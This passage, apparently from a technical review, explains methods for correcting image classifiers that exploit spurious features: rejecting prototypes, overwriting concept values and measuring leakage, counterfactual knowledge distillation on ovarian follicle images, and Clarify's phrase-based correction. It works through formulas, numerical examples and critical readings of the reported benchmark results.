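$$\ell_{\text{for}} = \frac{1}{v}\sum_{y}\max_{\mathbf{p}\in\mathcal{P}^y,\;\mathbf{f}\in\mathcal{F}_y}\text{act}(\mathbf{p},\mathbf{f}) \qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{rem}} = -\frac{1}{v}\sum_{y}\min_{\mathbf{p}\in\mathcal{P}^y,\;\mathbf{v}\in\mathcal{V}_y}\text{act}(\mathbf{p},\mathbf{v})$$

The forgetting loss $\ell_{\text{for}}$ penalises the closest resemblance between a prototype and a forbidden patch. Suppose a class has two prototypes, at squared distances of 0.1 and 4 from a forbidden patch of sky. The class contributes 2.40 to the sum, which drops to 0.22 if training also moves the nearer prototype to a squared distance of 4. The remembering loss $\ell_{\text{rem}}$ pulls prototypes towards the patches worth keeping.

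Deleting the bad prototype would be simpler, but the network could learn the same feature again with another prototype. Freezing the remaining prototypes prevents this, but they may be useless. When the researchers forced the two prototypes of a class to differ, one responded to the spurious feature and the other to nothing informative, because the spurious feature had been enough to classify the training images.

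### Squares, skies and chest X-rays

Bontempelli and colleagues took five species from a standard collection of bird photographs and put a coloured square at a random place in every training image of three of them. After the teacher rejected one example of each square, the network matched one trained on photographs without squares. An earlier method, IAIA-BL, penalises prototypes that respond to pixels outside a mask. With three masks it did no better than an uncorrected network, and even with a mask for every training image it did worse than the network corrected by rejecting squares. Randomly placed squares suit prototypes well because one rejected patch covers every location, while a mask describes only one image.

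They then used naturally occurring backgrounds and had other people judge the patches. From 20 species, they chose the five whose classification depended most on the background. For each round, they recruited ten new laypeople through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. The participants said whether each highlighted patch covered part of the bird or only the background. If at least 80% said "background", the program treated the patch as a spurious feature.

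Each answer took about six seconds, and the participants agreed 96% of the time. They identified 19 of 97 patches as background in the first round, 6 of 74 in the second and 3 of 78 in the third. By then the background no longer appeared in the strongest match of any prototype, so the procedure ended. Correcting one shortcut sometimes exposed another, as when a prototype for one species switched to the sea. The average F1 on the five species rose from 0.56 to 0.69. F1 rose by 0.26 for two of them, but only from 0.51 to 0.52 for another.

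The high agreement may partly reflect the easy question and the bonus participants earned for agreeing with each other. More importantly, participants did not have to work out which evidence was misleading, because the researchers had already decided that the background was the problem. The experiment does show that laypeople can tell a bird from a branch in six seconds, which is useful.

For chest X-rays, the researchers gave the feedback themselves and rejected only obvious mistakes, such as prototypes that matched an elbow or the area outside the body. The task was to separate patients with COVID-19 from people with no disease, and the test images came from different sources than the training images. After several rounds of feedback, F1 on the test images rose from 0.26 to 0.54.

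That doubling is less impressive than it sounds. The test set has 597 positive and 1,147 negative scans. If the score is the average of the F1 for each class, as in the test with squares, a program that called every scan positive would get 0.26 and a coin toss about 0.49. The uncorrected network called too many scans positive. The corrected one had stopped using elbows but had not learned much about lungs, and the researchers say that a medical expert could give more detailed feedback on which parts of the lungs are relevant. Without the remembering loss, F1 in the last two rounds was 0.44 and 0.40 instead of 0.55 and 0.54.

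Prototypes would not solve the grey cube problem, however. The cut-out patch would contain the cube as well as its colour, so forbidding the patch could push the network away from cubes altogether. Because a prototype is a piece of an image, rejecting one works best when the spurious feature is a separate object or part of the background.

### Correcting a concept value

A concept bottleneck model is closer to the table of objects. As defined in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), it has an encoder $g$, which predicts a list of named concepts from the image, and a head $f$, which predicts the class from the concepts alone:

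$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

If the encoder gets a concept wrong, a teacher can overwrite the concept's value, and the program runs the head again. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested this on grading osteoarthritis in knee X-rays. Supplying the true values of two concepts reduced the typical error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

But overwriting a value doesn't change the model's weights, so it corrects one prediction and leaves any shortcut in place. Suppose a model separates waterbirds from landbirds with two concepts, webbed feet ($c_1$) and water in the background ($c_2$), each 1 if present and −1 if absent. A positive score means "waterbird". The model is given a photograph of a duck on land.

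If the shortcut is in the encoder, the encoder predicts webbed feet from the surrounding water. The head computes $2c_1$, which is sound. For this duck the encoder predicts $c_1 = -0.8$, so the score is −1.6 and the probability of "waterbird" is 0.17. The teacher changes $c_1$ to 1, and the probability rises to 0.88. This correction doesn't change the encoder, so it predicts −0.8 again for the next duck on land.

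If the shortcut is in the head, the teacher may find no concept values to correct. Suppose the head computes $c_1 + 3c_2$ and the encoder predicts both concepts perfectly. For a waterbird on land, the score is 1 − 3 = −2, so the classifier wrongly predicts "landbird". The mistake is the weight of 3 on the water concept, and the teacher can correct it only by rejecting that concept for the whole class, as Stammer and colleagues do with colour.

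To remove the shortcut, developers have to turn the corrections into training data for the encoder or penalise the head for using the rejected concept. A model that responds well to corrections at the time of use may therefore depend on its shortcut as much as one that responds poorly. A model's accuracy doesn't predict how well it responds to corrections. In the experiments on knee X-rays, corrections helped a model with a linear head less than one with a non-linear head, although the two had been about equally accurate beforehand.

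### When the teacher is unsure

Tall grass may hide the duck's feet. If the teacher has to answer yes or no, they must guess, and the head that computes $2c_1$ gives "waterbird" a probability of either 0.88 or 0.12 depending on that guess. If the teacher could answer "60% sure", $c_1$ would be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the probability would be 0.60, which reflects the teacher's doubt.

Graded answers can cause problems when developers train the head separately on true concept values, because the head has then seen only definite answers and may respond badly to values in between. *Concept Bottleneck Models* notes the same mismatch when the head receives the encoder's uncertain predictions. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) studies unsure teachers using annotations from participants recruited on Prolific. Teachers' uncertainty matters particularly for medical images, where experts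 often cannot settle a finding from one picture.

### What a named concept really contains

All these corrections rely on a concept called "young" representing only youth. Often it also encodes other information that helps predict the class, a problem researchers call *leakage*. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that improves its prediction of "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

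Suppose the encoder gives "young" a value of 0.9 for young men in team shirts and 0.6 for young women without them. Both values round to "yes", so the concept is correct for everyone and a teacher sees no mistake. The head can still separate the two groups by checking whether the value is above 0.75. If the teacher then confirms that one of the women is young, the program sets her value to 1. The head changes its answer from "female" to "male", which is wrong even though the teacher was right.

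*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model achieves beyond what the true concepts would allow:

$$\Lambda = \max(\text{ACC}_f - \text{ACC}_{\text{optimal}},\; 0)$$

In the example, everyone is young, so with equal numbers of men and women the true concept permits only 50% accuracy. The model reaches 100%, so $\Lambda$ is 0.5. In practice, the best possible accuracy is hard to know. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* therefore trains two simple classifiers to predict the class, one from the true concept values and one from the model's predicted values, starting with the concepts least related to the class. If the predicted values of nearly irrelevant concepts predict the class much better than the true values do, those concepts carry hidden information.

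Rounding each concept value to yes or no stops extra information from leaking through the decimals. Stammer and colleagues did this for shape, size and colour, though for simplicity rather than to prevent leakage. However, rounding discards the encoder's uncertainty and doesn't help when the encoder infers one concept from another. Another remedy is a training penalty on the information the concepts carry. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested this on bird photographs by replacing one group of predicted concepts after another with the true values. Accuracy rose with each additional group, as it should if the model's head uses the concepts as intended. The replacements were always correct, so the test gives little evidence of how the model would respond to a hesitant or mistaken teacher.

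A short list of concepts cannot hold everything the classifier needs, so other designs give it more information. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes some that add unnamed concepts, which the model learns for itself, and others that give the head the image as well as the concepts. Either change can make the model less likely to encode extra information in the concept "young". However, a watermark can then influence the prediction without passing through any concept that a teacher could reject, which makes the shortcut harder to remove.

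## Judging altered images of ovarian follicles

In *counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD), a program alters an image until the student changes its prediction, and the teacher says whether the class has really changed. This is a simpler judgement than rejecting a region, a cluster or a concept, which requires the teacher to recognise the misleading evidence.

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin and the chemical company BASF developed the method for a toxicity test. Toxicologists compare the ovaries of the female offspring of treated and untreated rats to find out whether a chemical harms the development of egg cells. They count the follicles in microscope images. Each follicle contains an immature egg cell, surrounded by a single layer of granulosa cells if the follicle is *primordial* and by two or more if it is *growing*. Counting is slow and requires trained staff,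 so a reliable classifier would save a lot of work.

Growing follicles also tend to be larger, but size does not define the type. The dataset has 1,507 images:

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Primordial | 776 | 155 |
| Growing | 117 | 459 |

A classifier that used only size would correctly classify 776 + 459 = 1,235 images, or 82%, but its average group accuracy would be 50%. This correlation occurs naturally, because follicles grow as they mature.

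Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, started with a network that located and classified follicles with high test accuracy. They computed heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, expecting them to highlight the granulosa cells. The heatmaps did not, so the network was probably using something else, but the researchers could not tell what from the heatmaps. They then blacked out the tissue around each follicle, trained a classifier on the resulting images and generated counterfactuals. These turned a primordial follicle into a growing one by enlarging it without adding cells.

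The comparison was uncontrolled, because the heatmaps explained the original network and the counterfactuals explained the new classifier. The result is still plausible, because size and cell layers occupy the same pixels and a heatmap could look much the same whichever of them the network used.

### From a verdict to a training image

The algorithm needs a trained student, a set of labelled images, a program that generates counterfactuals and a teacher. Each round has four steps:

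1. For each image, the program generates a counterfactual that the student assigns to the other class.
2. The teacher compares the two images and says whether the causal feature has changed.
3. If it has not, the counterfactual is false, and the program adds it to the training set under the original label. If it has, the program discards the counterfactual.
4. The developers retrain the student on the enlarged set, and the next round begins.

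Suppose the student judges follicles by size alone. It correctly classifies the 776 small primordial and 459 large growing follicles. The program makes one counterfactual of each follicle by changing only its size, and the teacher recognises all of them as false. The table shows how the training set would change.

| Group | Original images | False counterfactuals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small primordial | 776 | 0 | 776 |
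| Large primordial | 155 | 776 | 931 |
| Small growing | 117 | 459 | 576 |
| Large growing | 459 | 0 | 459 |

After the correction, primordial follicles outnumber growing ones among both the small and the large images. A classifier using only image size could therefore reach at most 62% accuracy, by labelling every image "primordial". Before the correction, size alone gave 82%.

A false counterfactual works like a counterexample in CAIPI, since both change something irrelevant and keep the label. In CAIPI the teacher has to mark what to replace, but here the search changes whatever the student responds to, and the teacher may not notice that the follicle has grown. The effect also resembles that of Class Artifact Compensation, which adds a spurious feature to images of every class, but here nobody has to label the images that contain the feature.

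The 2023 version also added true counterfactuals, under their new label. The algorithm that Bender and colleagues published in October 2025 adds only the false ones, although the accompanying text still describes adding both. Delzer and Bender explain that it makes sense to discard the true ones because they usually fall into groups that are already large. If the program gives a small primordial follicle more cell layers and also enlarges it, the result is a large growing follicle. There are already 459 of those, and adding another would strengthen the correlation.

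The method can also fill a group that has no images. If every primordial follicle in the collection were small, Group DRO and DFR would have no large ones to give more weight to, but the generator could still enlarge the small ones.

### Keeping the altered images realistic

The simplest way to change a prediction is to adjust each pixel along the gradient of the student's output. This usually adds only faint noise, so the original and altered follicles would look the same to the teacher.

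In 2023, Bender and colleagues avoided this with a normalizing flow, a network that converts an image into a list of numbers, called its code, and converts the code back into the same image. The flow learns from real images, so small changes to a code tend to produce other realistic images. The program changes the code instead of the pixels:

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\frac{\partial f_{c'}(g(z))}{\partial z}$$

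Here $z$ is the code, $g$ turns it into an image, $f_{c'}$ is the probability the student assigns to the target class $c'$, and $\eta$ is the step size.

To see why this helps, suppose an image has only two properties, the follicle's size and the strength of a noise pattern. The student's output rises by 1 for each unit of size and by 5 for each unit of noise. A step along the gradient in the image would change size and noise by (1, 5), so most of the change would be noise. Real images differ a lot in size and hardly at all in this noise, so the flow has learned a code in which one unit of the first number changes the size by 1 and one unit of the second changes the noise by only 0.1. The gradient for the code is (1 × 1, 5 × 0.1) = (1, 0.5). A step in that direction changes the image by (1 × 1, 0.5 × 0.1) = (1, 0.05), so nearly all of the change is in the size.

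The program continued the search until the student was 80% confident in the new class. If it had stopped as soon as the prediction changed, the image would have been at the student's boundary between the classes and would barely have moved that boundary in retraining. Going much further could have produced a follicle that no longer resembled the original, so the teacher could not have compared the two.

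### Smoothness, sparsity and diversity

The 2025 version of CFKD generates images with the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), which Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*. SCE replaces the flow with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images step by step. The program adds noise to the image, lets the diffusion model clean it, and calculates which change to the original image would move the cleaned version towards the other class. Changes that the cleaning would erase have little influence on this calculation. The diffusion model can learn from the same biased images as the student, as Delzer and Bender's did.

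A student's output can rise and fall abruptly even between realistic images, so the search may get stuck in a dip or exploit a tiny bump that reflects little of how the student usually decides. SCE therefore trains a second network to imitate the student but with smoother output. The training includes blends of two images, softened labels and images altered to mislead the network. The search follows the gradient of this smoother copy, but the program uses the real student to check whether the prediction has changed.

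For *sparsity*, a penalty discourages changing many pixels, and after every step the program restores the original pixels in regions that don't need to change. Most earlier methods looked for the smallest possible change. Bender and colleagues argue that this is the wrong goal for a face halfway between serious and smiling, because a faint mixture of unrelated changes could be smaller than a clear change to the mouth, which a person would understand much more easily.

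For *diversity*, the program locks the direction of each counterfactual it finds, so the next one for the same image has to change something else. With a classifier of blond hair, SCE darkened the hair in one counterfactual and altered male and female features in another. A teacher who saw only the first would have no reason to suspect a shortcut.

The researchers tested each component by removing it and correcting a student on Squares, where the background is the spurious feature. They measured the *gain*, which is the share of the student's errors that the correction removes:

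$$\text{Gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{1 - \text{accuracy before}}$$

An improvement from 50% to 95% accuracy, for example, is a gain of 90%.

| Version of the generator | Predictions changed | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 93.4% |
| Without the diffusion model | 48.5% | 32.8% |
| Without smoothing | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Without sparsity | 100% | 68.7% |
| Without diversity | 98.0% | 89.9% |

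Without smoothing, the search almost always failed, so the teacher had hardly anything to judge. Locking directions that had already been used added only 3.5 percentage points, perhaps because Squares has a single shortcut. Locking may matter more for a student that uses several shortcuts.

Follicles are a harder case for this generator. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) points out that SCE can separate two features only if they are in different parts of the image. A follicle's size and its cell layers are in the same place, so a counterfactual might change both. The teacher would then call it true even if the student had responded mainly to the size.

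### Feedback accuracy

Developers have to decide when to stop and which round produced the best student. Validation accuracy does not reveal a shortcut, and average group accuracy requires group labels, which CFKD is meant to work without.

The researchers use *feedback accuracy* instead. The program generates counterfactuals for the validation images, and the teacher judges them as before:

$$\text{ACC}_{\text{feedback}} = \frac{\text{counterfactuals the teacher accepts as true}}{\text{all counterfactuals judged}}$$

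Suppose the teacher judges 200 counterfactuals. If 180 of them only change the follicle's size, feedback accuracy is 20/200 = 10%. If the corrected student requires new cell layers in 150 of the next 200, feedback accuracy rises to 75%, which means the student's criteria for a growing follicle match the teacher's more often.

In 2023, Bender and colleagues checked the measure on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature was brightness. During the correction, feedback accuracy rose along with accuracy on test images without the correlation, while validation accuracy fell. The result was similar on bowel cancer tissue, where the spurious feature was the strength of a purple stain. Feedback accuracy peaked in the same round as test accuracy, but validation accuracy did not.

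Feedback accuracy depends on both the teacher and the generator. A teacher who accepts everything would give any student a perfect score. A generator that can change only small details would never reveal that a student relies on the colour of the whole image, so the score could be high while the shortcut remained.

### Results with an oracle

The October 2025 paper compares CFKD with other corrections on five datasets. Four have 1,000 images each and the 490/10/10/490 split, which gives a correlation of 0.96 between the class and the spurious feature. These are Squares, the smiling faces with a watermark, the blond-hair task and Camelyon17 (tissue images from two hospitals). The fifth is the follicle dataset. The table gives average group accuracy in per cent. DiffAug uses a diffusion model to produce varied copies of the training images without any feedback.

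| Dataset | Uncorrected | DiffAug | Group DRO | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 54.9 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.3 | 63.1 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | 72.7 | 72.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 65.9 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

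CFKD came first on every dataset except Camelyon17, where RR-ClArC was 2.6 points better. DiffAug made no difference on three of the datasets, so extra generated images don't help much unless they address the student's mistake.

Bender and colleagues note that the comparison favoured the other methods, because Group DRO, DFR and both versions of ClArC received perfect group labels. In practice somebody would have to produce these labels, and some would be wrong. But CFKD also had an advantage, because its oracle teacher had learned from data without the spurious correlation.

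CFKD still improved the student when the researchers removed the correlation from the training images, which suggests that this advantage mattered. They attribute the improvement to other, unknown spurious features that the teacher helped to correct. The student may also have learned more about the task from a teacher trained on more varied data. Either way, the improvements in the table may not come entirely from removing the known shortcut.

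The size of CFKD's lead on the follicle images is uncertain. Delzer and Bender report the same 83.9% for CFKD but 72.5% for the uncorrected student and 82.7% for DFR, so CFKD's lead over DFR shrinks from 10.6 points to 1.2. They tested on a tenth of the images, or about 150, so a gap of 1.2 points could easily be due to chance.

For Camelyon17, Bender and colleagues also started from UNI, a large network already trained on many tissue images. When they trained only a new last layer on top of it, CFKD raised the classifier from 70.6% to 75.2%. When they adjusted the whole of UNI, CFKD raised it from 67.9% to 70.6%. Starting from UNI reduced the initial problem, but a small network trained from scratch gave the best corrected classifier, rising from 55.3% to 78.7%.

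### The teacher can judge only what the generator produces

To see how much the generator mattered, the researchers replaced SCE with three older diffusion-based generators, ACE, DiME and FastDiME. The table again gives the average group accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 88.1 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.4 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
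| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 48.4 | 50.8 | 78.7 |

ACE was almost as good as SCE on the smiling faces but had no effect on the other two datasets. Bender and colleagues say that older generators tend to alter features that cover few pixels. This would explain ACE's results, because a watermark is small, while a background or the colour of a tissue slide fills most of the picture.

On Camelyon17, DiME and FastDiME left the student worse than before. One likely reason is that many of their counterfactuals exploited quirks of the student instead of the features it normally uses. Bender and colleagues tested for this in the SCE paper by training a second network to imitate the student and checking whether the same altered images also changed the second network's prediction. On tissue images from Camelyon17, 45% of DiME's counterfactuals, 60% of FastDiME's and all of SCE's did. If an image changes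 the prediction only through a quirk, a good teacher will call it false, and training on it mostly teaches the student to ignore that quirk.

SCE also had difficulty with tissue images in the same paper. All the cancerous images came from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another. SCE changed the prediction for only 53% of the images, and the correction removed 22% of the student's errors. The method can work without any examples of the rare groups, but it worked much less well on real tissue than on squares.

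### Who can be the teacher

The *oracle teacher* compares its own prediction for the counterfactual with the student's. If they agree, the program treats the class as changed and discards the image. If they disagree, the program adds the image under its original label. Researchers can repeat an experiment with an oracle exactly, but the oracle can be wrong. The 2023 oracle for blond hair reached only 91% accuracy, which the researchers attributed partly to photographs of people who were bald or wore hats. They also acknowledge that an oracle makes no sense outside experiments, since anyone with the data to train one should train the student on that data.

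The *human teacher* uses a web page that shows the original next to the counterfactual, with two buttons for the verdict. The person needs to know what distinguishes a growing follicle but nothing about neural networks. The drawback is that the teacher must give many verdicts. Delzer and Bender generated four counterfactuals per image in a single round, or 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000 images. Laypeople in the study by Bontempelli and colleagues needed six seconds to recognise a background patch. At that rate, one person would need nearly seven hours to judge all 4,000 counterfactuals. An expert examining cell layers would probably take longer.

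A *human who sorts clusters* can work faster. For each pair, the program calculates the difference between the codes of the original and the counterfactual. It then uses t-SNE, a technique for drawing high-dimensional data on a flat map, to place pairs with similar changes close together. The teacher looks at examples and draws boxes around the clusters in which the class has not changed. All counterfactuals outside the boxes count as true. If the teacher overlooked a false one, the 2023 version, which also added true counterfactuals, would therefore have added it to the training set with the wrong label. The version that adds only false ones would leave it out. The approach also fails if t-SNE mixes different kinds of change in one cluster.

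A *mask-based teacher* is a program that checks where the image changed. It needs a mask $M$ that is 1 at pixels belonging to the causal feature and −1 everywhere else, and it calculates

$$s = \sum_{d} M_d\,\lvert x_d - \tilde{x}_d\rvert$$

where $x$ is the original and $\tilde{x}$ the counterfactual. A positive score means that most of the change was in the causal region, so the program treats the counterfactual as true. A negative score means that it is false. The rule is crude when the two regions differ greatly in size. If 100 pixels of a square each change by 0.5 and 4,000 background pixels each change by a barely visible 0.02, the score is 50 − 80 = −30. The program would call the counterfactual false although the square clearly changed. The rule also has no way to separate a follicle's size from its cell layers where the two overlap.

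The control is a *random teacher*, which accepts or rejects each counterfactual with equal probability. Some of the images it adds have changed class but keep their old label, such as a square that has turned from dark to bright but is still labelled "dark". These images teach the student the opposite of the right rule.

### Two comparisons of teachers

The 2023 comparison used the photographs of celebrities, with the strongest possible correlation between blond hair and added brightness. The researchers brightened every picture of a blond person and darkened every other picture, by up to 24 on a scale from 0 to 255. Before correction, the student did no better than chance on test images without this pattern. Feedback from the oracle, the human and the human sorting clusters then improved it by similar amounts over several rounds.

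The correction therefore does not depend on an oracle. The teachers only had to say whether the person still had blond hair, which most people can do at a glance, and did not have to notice the brightness. This is an advantage over heatmaps, which would have highlighted the entire photograph. Although the correction worked, Bender and colleagues found it hard to tell from some of the altered photographs what the student had been using.

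In the 2025 comparison on Squares, the oracle did best and random verdicts reduced the student to chance level. The comparison used one round of CFKD and a correlation of 0.6, which means that about 80% of the images in each class have the typical background. The human may have done slightly worse than the oracle because the class depends on whether the square is brighter than a fixed midpoint, which is hard to judge by eye when the two are close.

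The correlation in this comparison was much weaker than the 0.96 in the main results. Because 20% of the images already contradicted the shortcut, the student could learn more from the original data, so the comparison does not show how well a human would do in the harder setting. Also, almost anyone can perform either task. Neither paper reports how many people served as teachers or how often they agreed.

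Agreement between experts matters more when pathologists judge the images. Two experts may disagree about a real follicle whose second layer has only begun to form, and a generator may produce blurred or incomplete cells. An expert could be unsure whether the follicle has changed type, but the web page has only two buttons, so the expert can't record that doubt.

In 2023, the researchers themselves acted as teachers to correct the follicle classifier, judging 100 counterfactuals in each of three rounds. Before the correction, the program turned growing follicles into primordial ones by shrinking them. Afterwards, its edits were aimed at removing granulosa cells instead, as a biologist would expect. The evidence for this change is a few pictures. The researchers had no follicle images without the correlation, so they did not measure whether the corrected classifier was more accurate.

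The 83.9% reported for follicles in 2025 presumably comes from an oracle, because that paper uses a human teacher only in the comparison on Squares. The result suggests that good verdicts can correct the classifier, but not that pathologists would give such verdicts on thousands of generated images.

### One verdict for many images

The 2026 paper by Bender and colleagues reduces the teacher's work by changing how the program makes counterfactuals. It uses a large pretrained network to convert each image into a list of numbers $z$, and a dictionary of directions in which each direction ideally represents one feature. To alter feature $k$, the program moves the image along the direction $v_k$:

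$$z' = z + (c'_k - c_k)\,v_k$$

Here $c_k$ is the image's current value for the feature, and $c'_k$ is the highest or lowest value in the validation images. A diffusion model then turns $z'$ into a picture. The method is up to 2,000 times as fast as earlier ones because it calculates the change in one step instead of searching for it. It can also change features that overlap in the image, which SCE cannot separate.

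All counterfactuals made with the same direction should change the same thing, so the teacher can judge them together. The program shows a set of before-and-after pairs, and the teacher labels the direction as true, false or unrealistic. With 20 directions, three students and 50 counterfactuals per direction for each student, the teacher needs to give only 20 verdicts, instead of 20 × 3 × 50 = 3,000 if every image were judged separately.

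The researchers tried this on a classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars in ordinary photographs. A program ranked the directions by how many counterfactuals changed the classifier's prediction, and one near the top was automatically labelled "tracks". The before-and-after pairs showed that it represented something more specific, a central view down a receding railway track. The teacher, who was the paper's first author, marked this direction as spurious, and one round of correction raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. Most of the paper's other corrections again used an oracle that judged each image separately.

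Grouping the images helps only if each direction has one meaning. If a direction enlarges some follicles and adds cells to others, no single verdict is right for all of them. A wrong verdict also has wider effects than it would for an individual image, because the program applies it to every counterfactual made with that direction and to every student that uses the same pretrained network.

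## Describing the mistake in a sentence

Counterfactual knowledge distillation may ask the teacher for thousands of verdicts on altered images. A teacher who can see what the student's mistakes have in common could instead write it down once. Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022) had already tried this with text in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, which corrected a review classifier with sentences such as "if a review gives 2 stars, the sentiment is negative". One to seven such sentences raised accuracy by about 1 to 4 percentage points on different parts of the data.

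An image classifier does not process words, so something has to connect the teacher's sentence to the pictures. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, which can rate how well any phrase fits any image. The paper's interface is also called Clarify.

### What the teacher sees and types

The interface shows validation images from one class at a time, with the student's correct classifications on the left and its errors on the right. For waterbirds, the left side might show birds on lakes and the right side birds among trees. The teacher looks for the difference and completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ____ in it."

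If the teacher types "forest", the program sorts the validation images into those that match the phrase and those that don't. It displays an *error score* from 0 to 1, which measures how well the phrase separates the mistakes from the correct predictions. The teacher can then try other phrases. A low score may mean that the teacher has misjudged the pattern or that CLIP has matched the word to the wrong images. The sorted images help the teacher tell which. For example, a teacher who types "red" and sees that the program has missed many red objects can try "crimson".

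The teacher only has to say where the student fails, which Lee and colleagues consider easier than stating everything that makes a bird a waterbird. Unlike the concept rules for coloured blocks, the teacher's phrase doesn't need a table of properties prepared in advance.

### From a phrase to a score

CLIP contains one network for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists for a picture and its own caption point in similar directions. The similarity between image $I$ and phrase $T$ is the cosine of the angle between their lists $e_i$ and $e_t$:

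$$\text{sim}(I,T) = \frac{e_i \cdot e_t}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_t\rVert}$$

The table gives invented similarities for eight validation images of waterbirds. The student relies on the background, so it mistakes the three birds in the forest for landbirds.

| Surroundings | Student's answer | Similarity to "forest" | Similarity to "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | right | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Beach | right | 0.16 | 0.24 |
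| Harbour | right | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Lake | right | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Lake with a wooded shore | right | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Bamboo | wrong | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Pine trees | wrong | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Forest path | wrong | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The program now looks for the threshold $\tau$ that best separates the wrong answers from the right ones. With a threshold of 0.19 for "forest", all three mistakes are above it and four of the five correct predictions are below it. The balanced accuracy is (100% + 80%) / 2 = 90%. The error score rescales this so that guessing gives 0:

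$$\text{error score} = 2\,(\text{Acc}_\tau - 0.5) = 2\,(0.9 - 0.5) = 0.8$$

The word "bird" fits every image about equally well but still scores 0.2. Its best threshold, just above 0.24, puts all three mistakes on one side and one correct prediction on the other. Because the program picks the most favourable threshold, a useless phrase can get a positive score by chance, especially with few images.

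### From two groups to a corrected student

The program uses the phrase and the threshold to split the *training* images of the class into two groups, one above the threshold and one at or below it. It then trains the student with Group DRO on these groups, using CLIP's estimates in place of group labels. The error score does not enter the retraining loss directly. Images of the other classes must also stay in training, or the student could lower the loss of both groups by always predicting "waterbird". Lee and colleagues retrain only the student's last layer, and also tried a version that gives both groups equal weight.

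Suppose the training set has 95 waterbirds on water and 5 in forests. A student that uses the background has an average loss of 0.1 on the water images and 2.5 on the forest images. A student that uses the bird has an average loss of 0.4 on both. Standard training favors the first student, because its average loss over the whole set is (95 × 0.1 + 5 × 2.5) / 100 = 0.22, which is lower than 0.4.

As in the table, CLIP wrongly places 19 of the water images, a fifth of them, in the forest group. The first student's loss on that group is then (5 × 2.5 + 19 × 0.1) / 24 = 0.60. This is higher than 0.4, so training now prefers the student that looks at the bird. But if the phrase matched 45 of the water images instead of 19, the loss would be only 0.34 and training would prefer the shortcut again. The split can therefore contain many errors, but the rarer the exceptions are, the fewer misplaced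 images it takes to outweigh them.

### What 26 people achieved

Lee and colleagues recruited 26 people through Prolific. All lived in the United States, spoke English as their main language and had some programming experience, but they did not need to know about machine learning. After a short tutorial, each participant described the student's mistakes on the class with the most errors in each of two datasets, Waterbirds and the photographs of blond and dark-haired celebrities. They took 2.7 minutes per dataset on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 minutes.

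The table gives accuracies in per cent for students built on a small CLIP network. For each participant, the researchers used the phrase that gave the highest worst-group accuracy.

| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, overall | Hair colour, worst group | Hair colour, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 63.4 | 96.0 | 31.1 | 95.4 |
| Labels only, classes balanced | 48.6 | 95.2 | 65.8 | 93.4 |
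| Clarify, average participant | 69.8 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 93.2 |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 92.9 |
| DFR | 78.7 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 91.9 |
| Group DRO | 81.3 | 88.1 | 89.2 | 91.8 |

The best participants came close to the methods that need group labels, which is impressive for a few minutes' work. The average result on Waterbirds was much weaker, with worst-group accuracy 6.4 percentage points above plain training and overall accuracy almost 12 points below it. The standard deviation between participants was 9.0 points, so a participant one standard deviation below the average reached about 61% on the worst group, slightly less than the uncorrected student. On hair colour, the standard deviation was only 3.1 points.

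Lee and colleagues report an average improvement of 17.1%, but they don't specify the baseline, and none of the label-only results in their comparison gives that figure when used as one. An earlier workshop version, *Interactive Model Correction with Natural Language*, reported an average improvement of 7.3%.

Choosing each person's phrase by worst group accuracy also overstates how well the method would work in practice, because it requires the group labels that Clarify is meant to replace. A real user would have to choose by error score, and the two criteria often led to different phrases. For hair colour, where gender is the known spurious feature, "men" was the most common phrase among those with the highest error scores, but only seven of the 26 phrases chosen by worst group accuracy mention men or women. The others include "glasses", "pink" and "white backgrounds".

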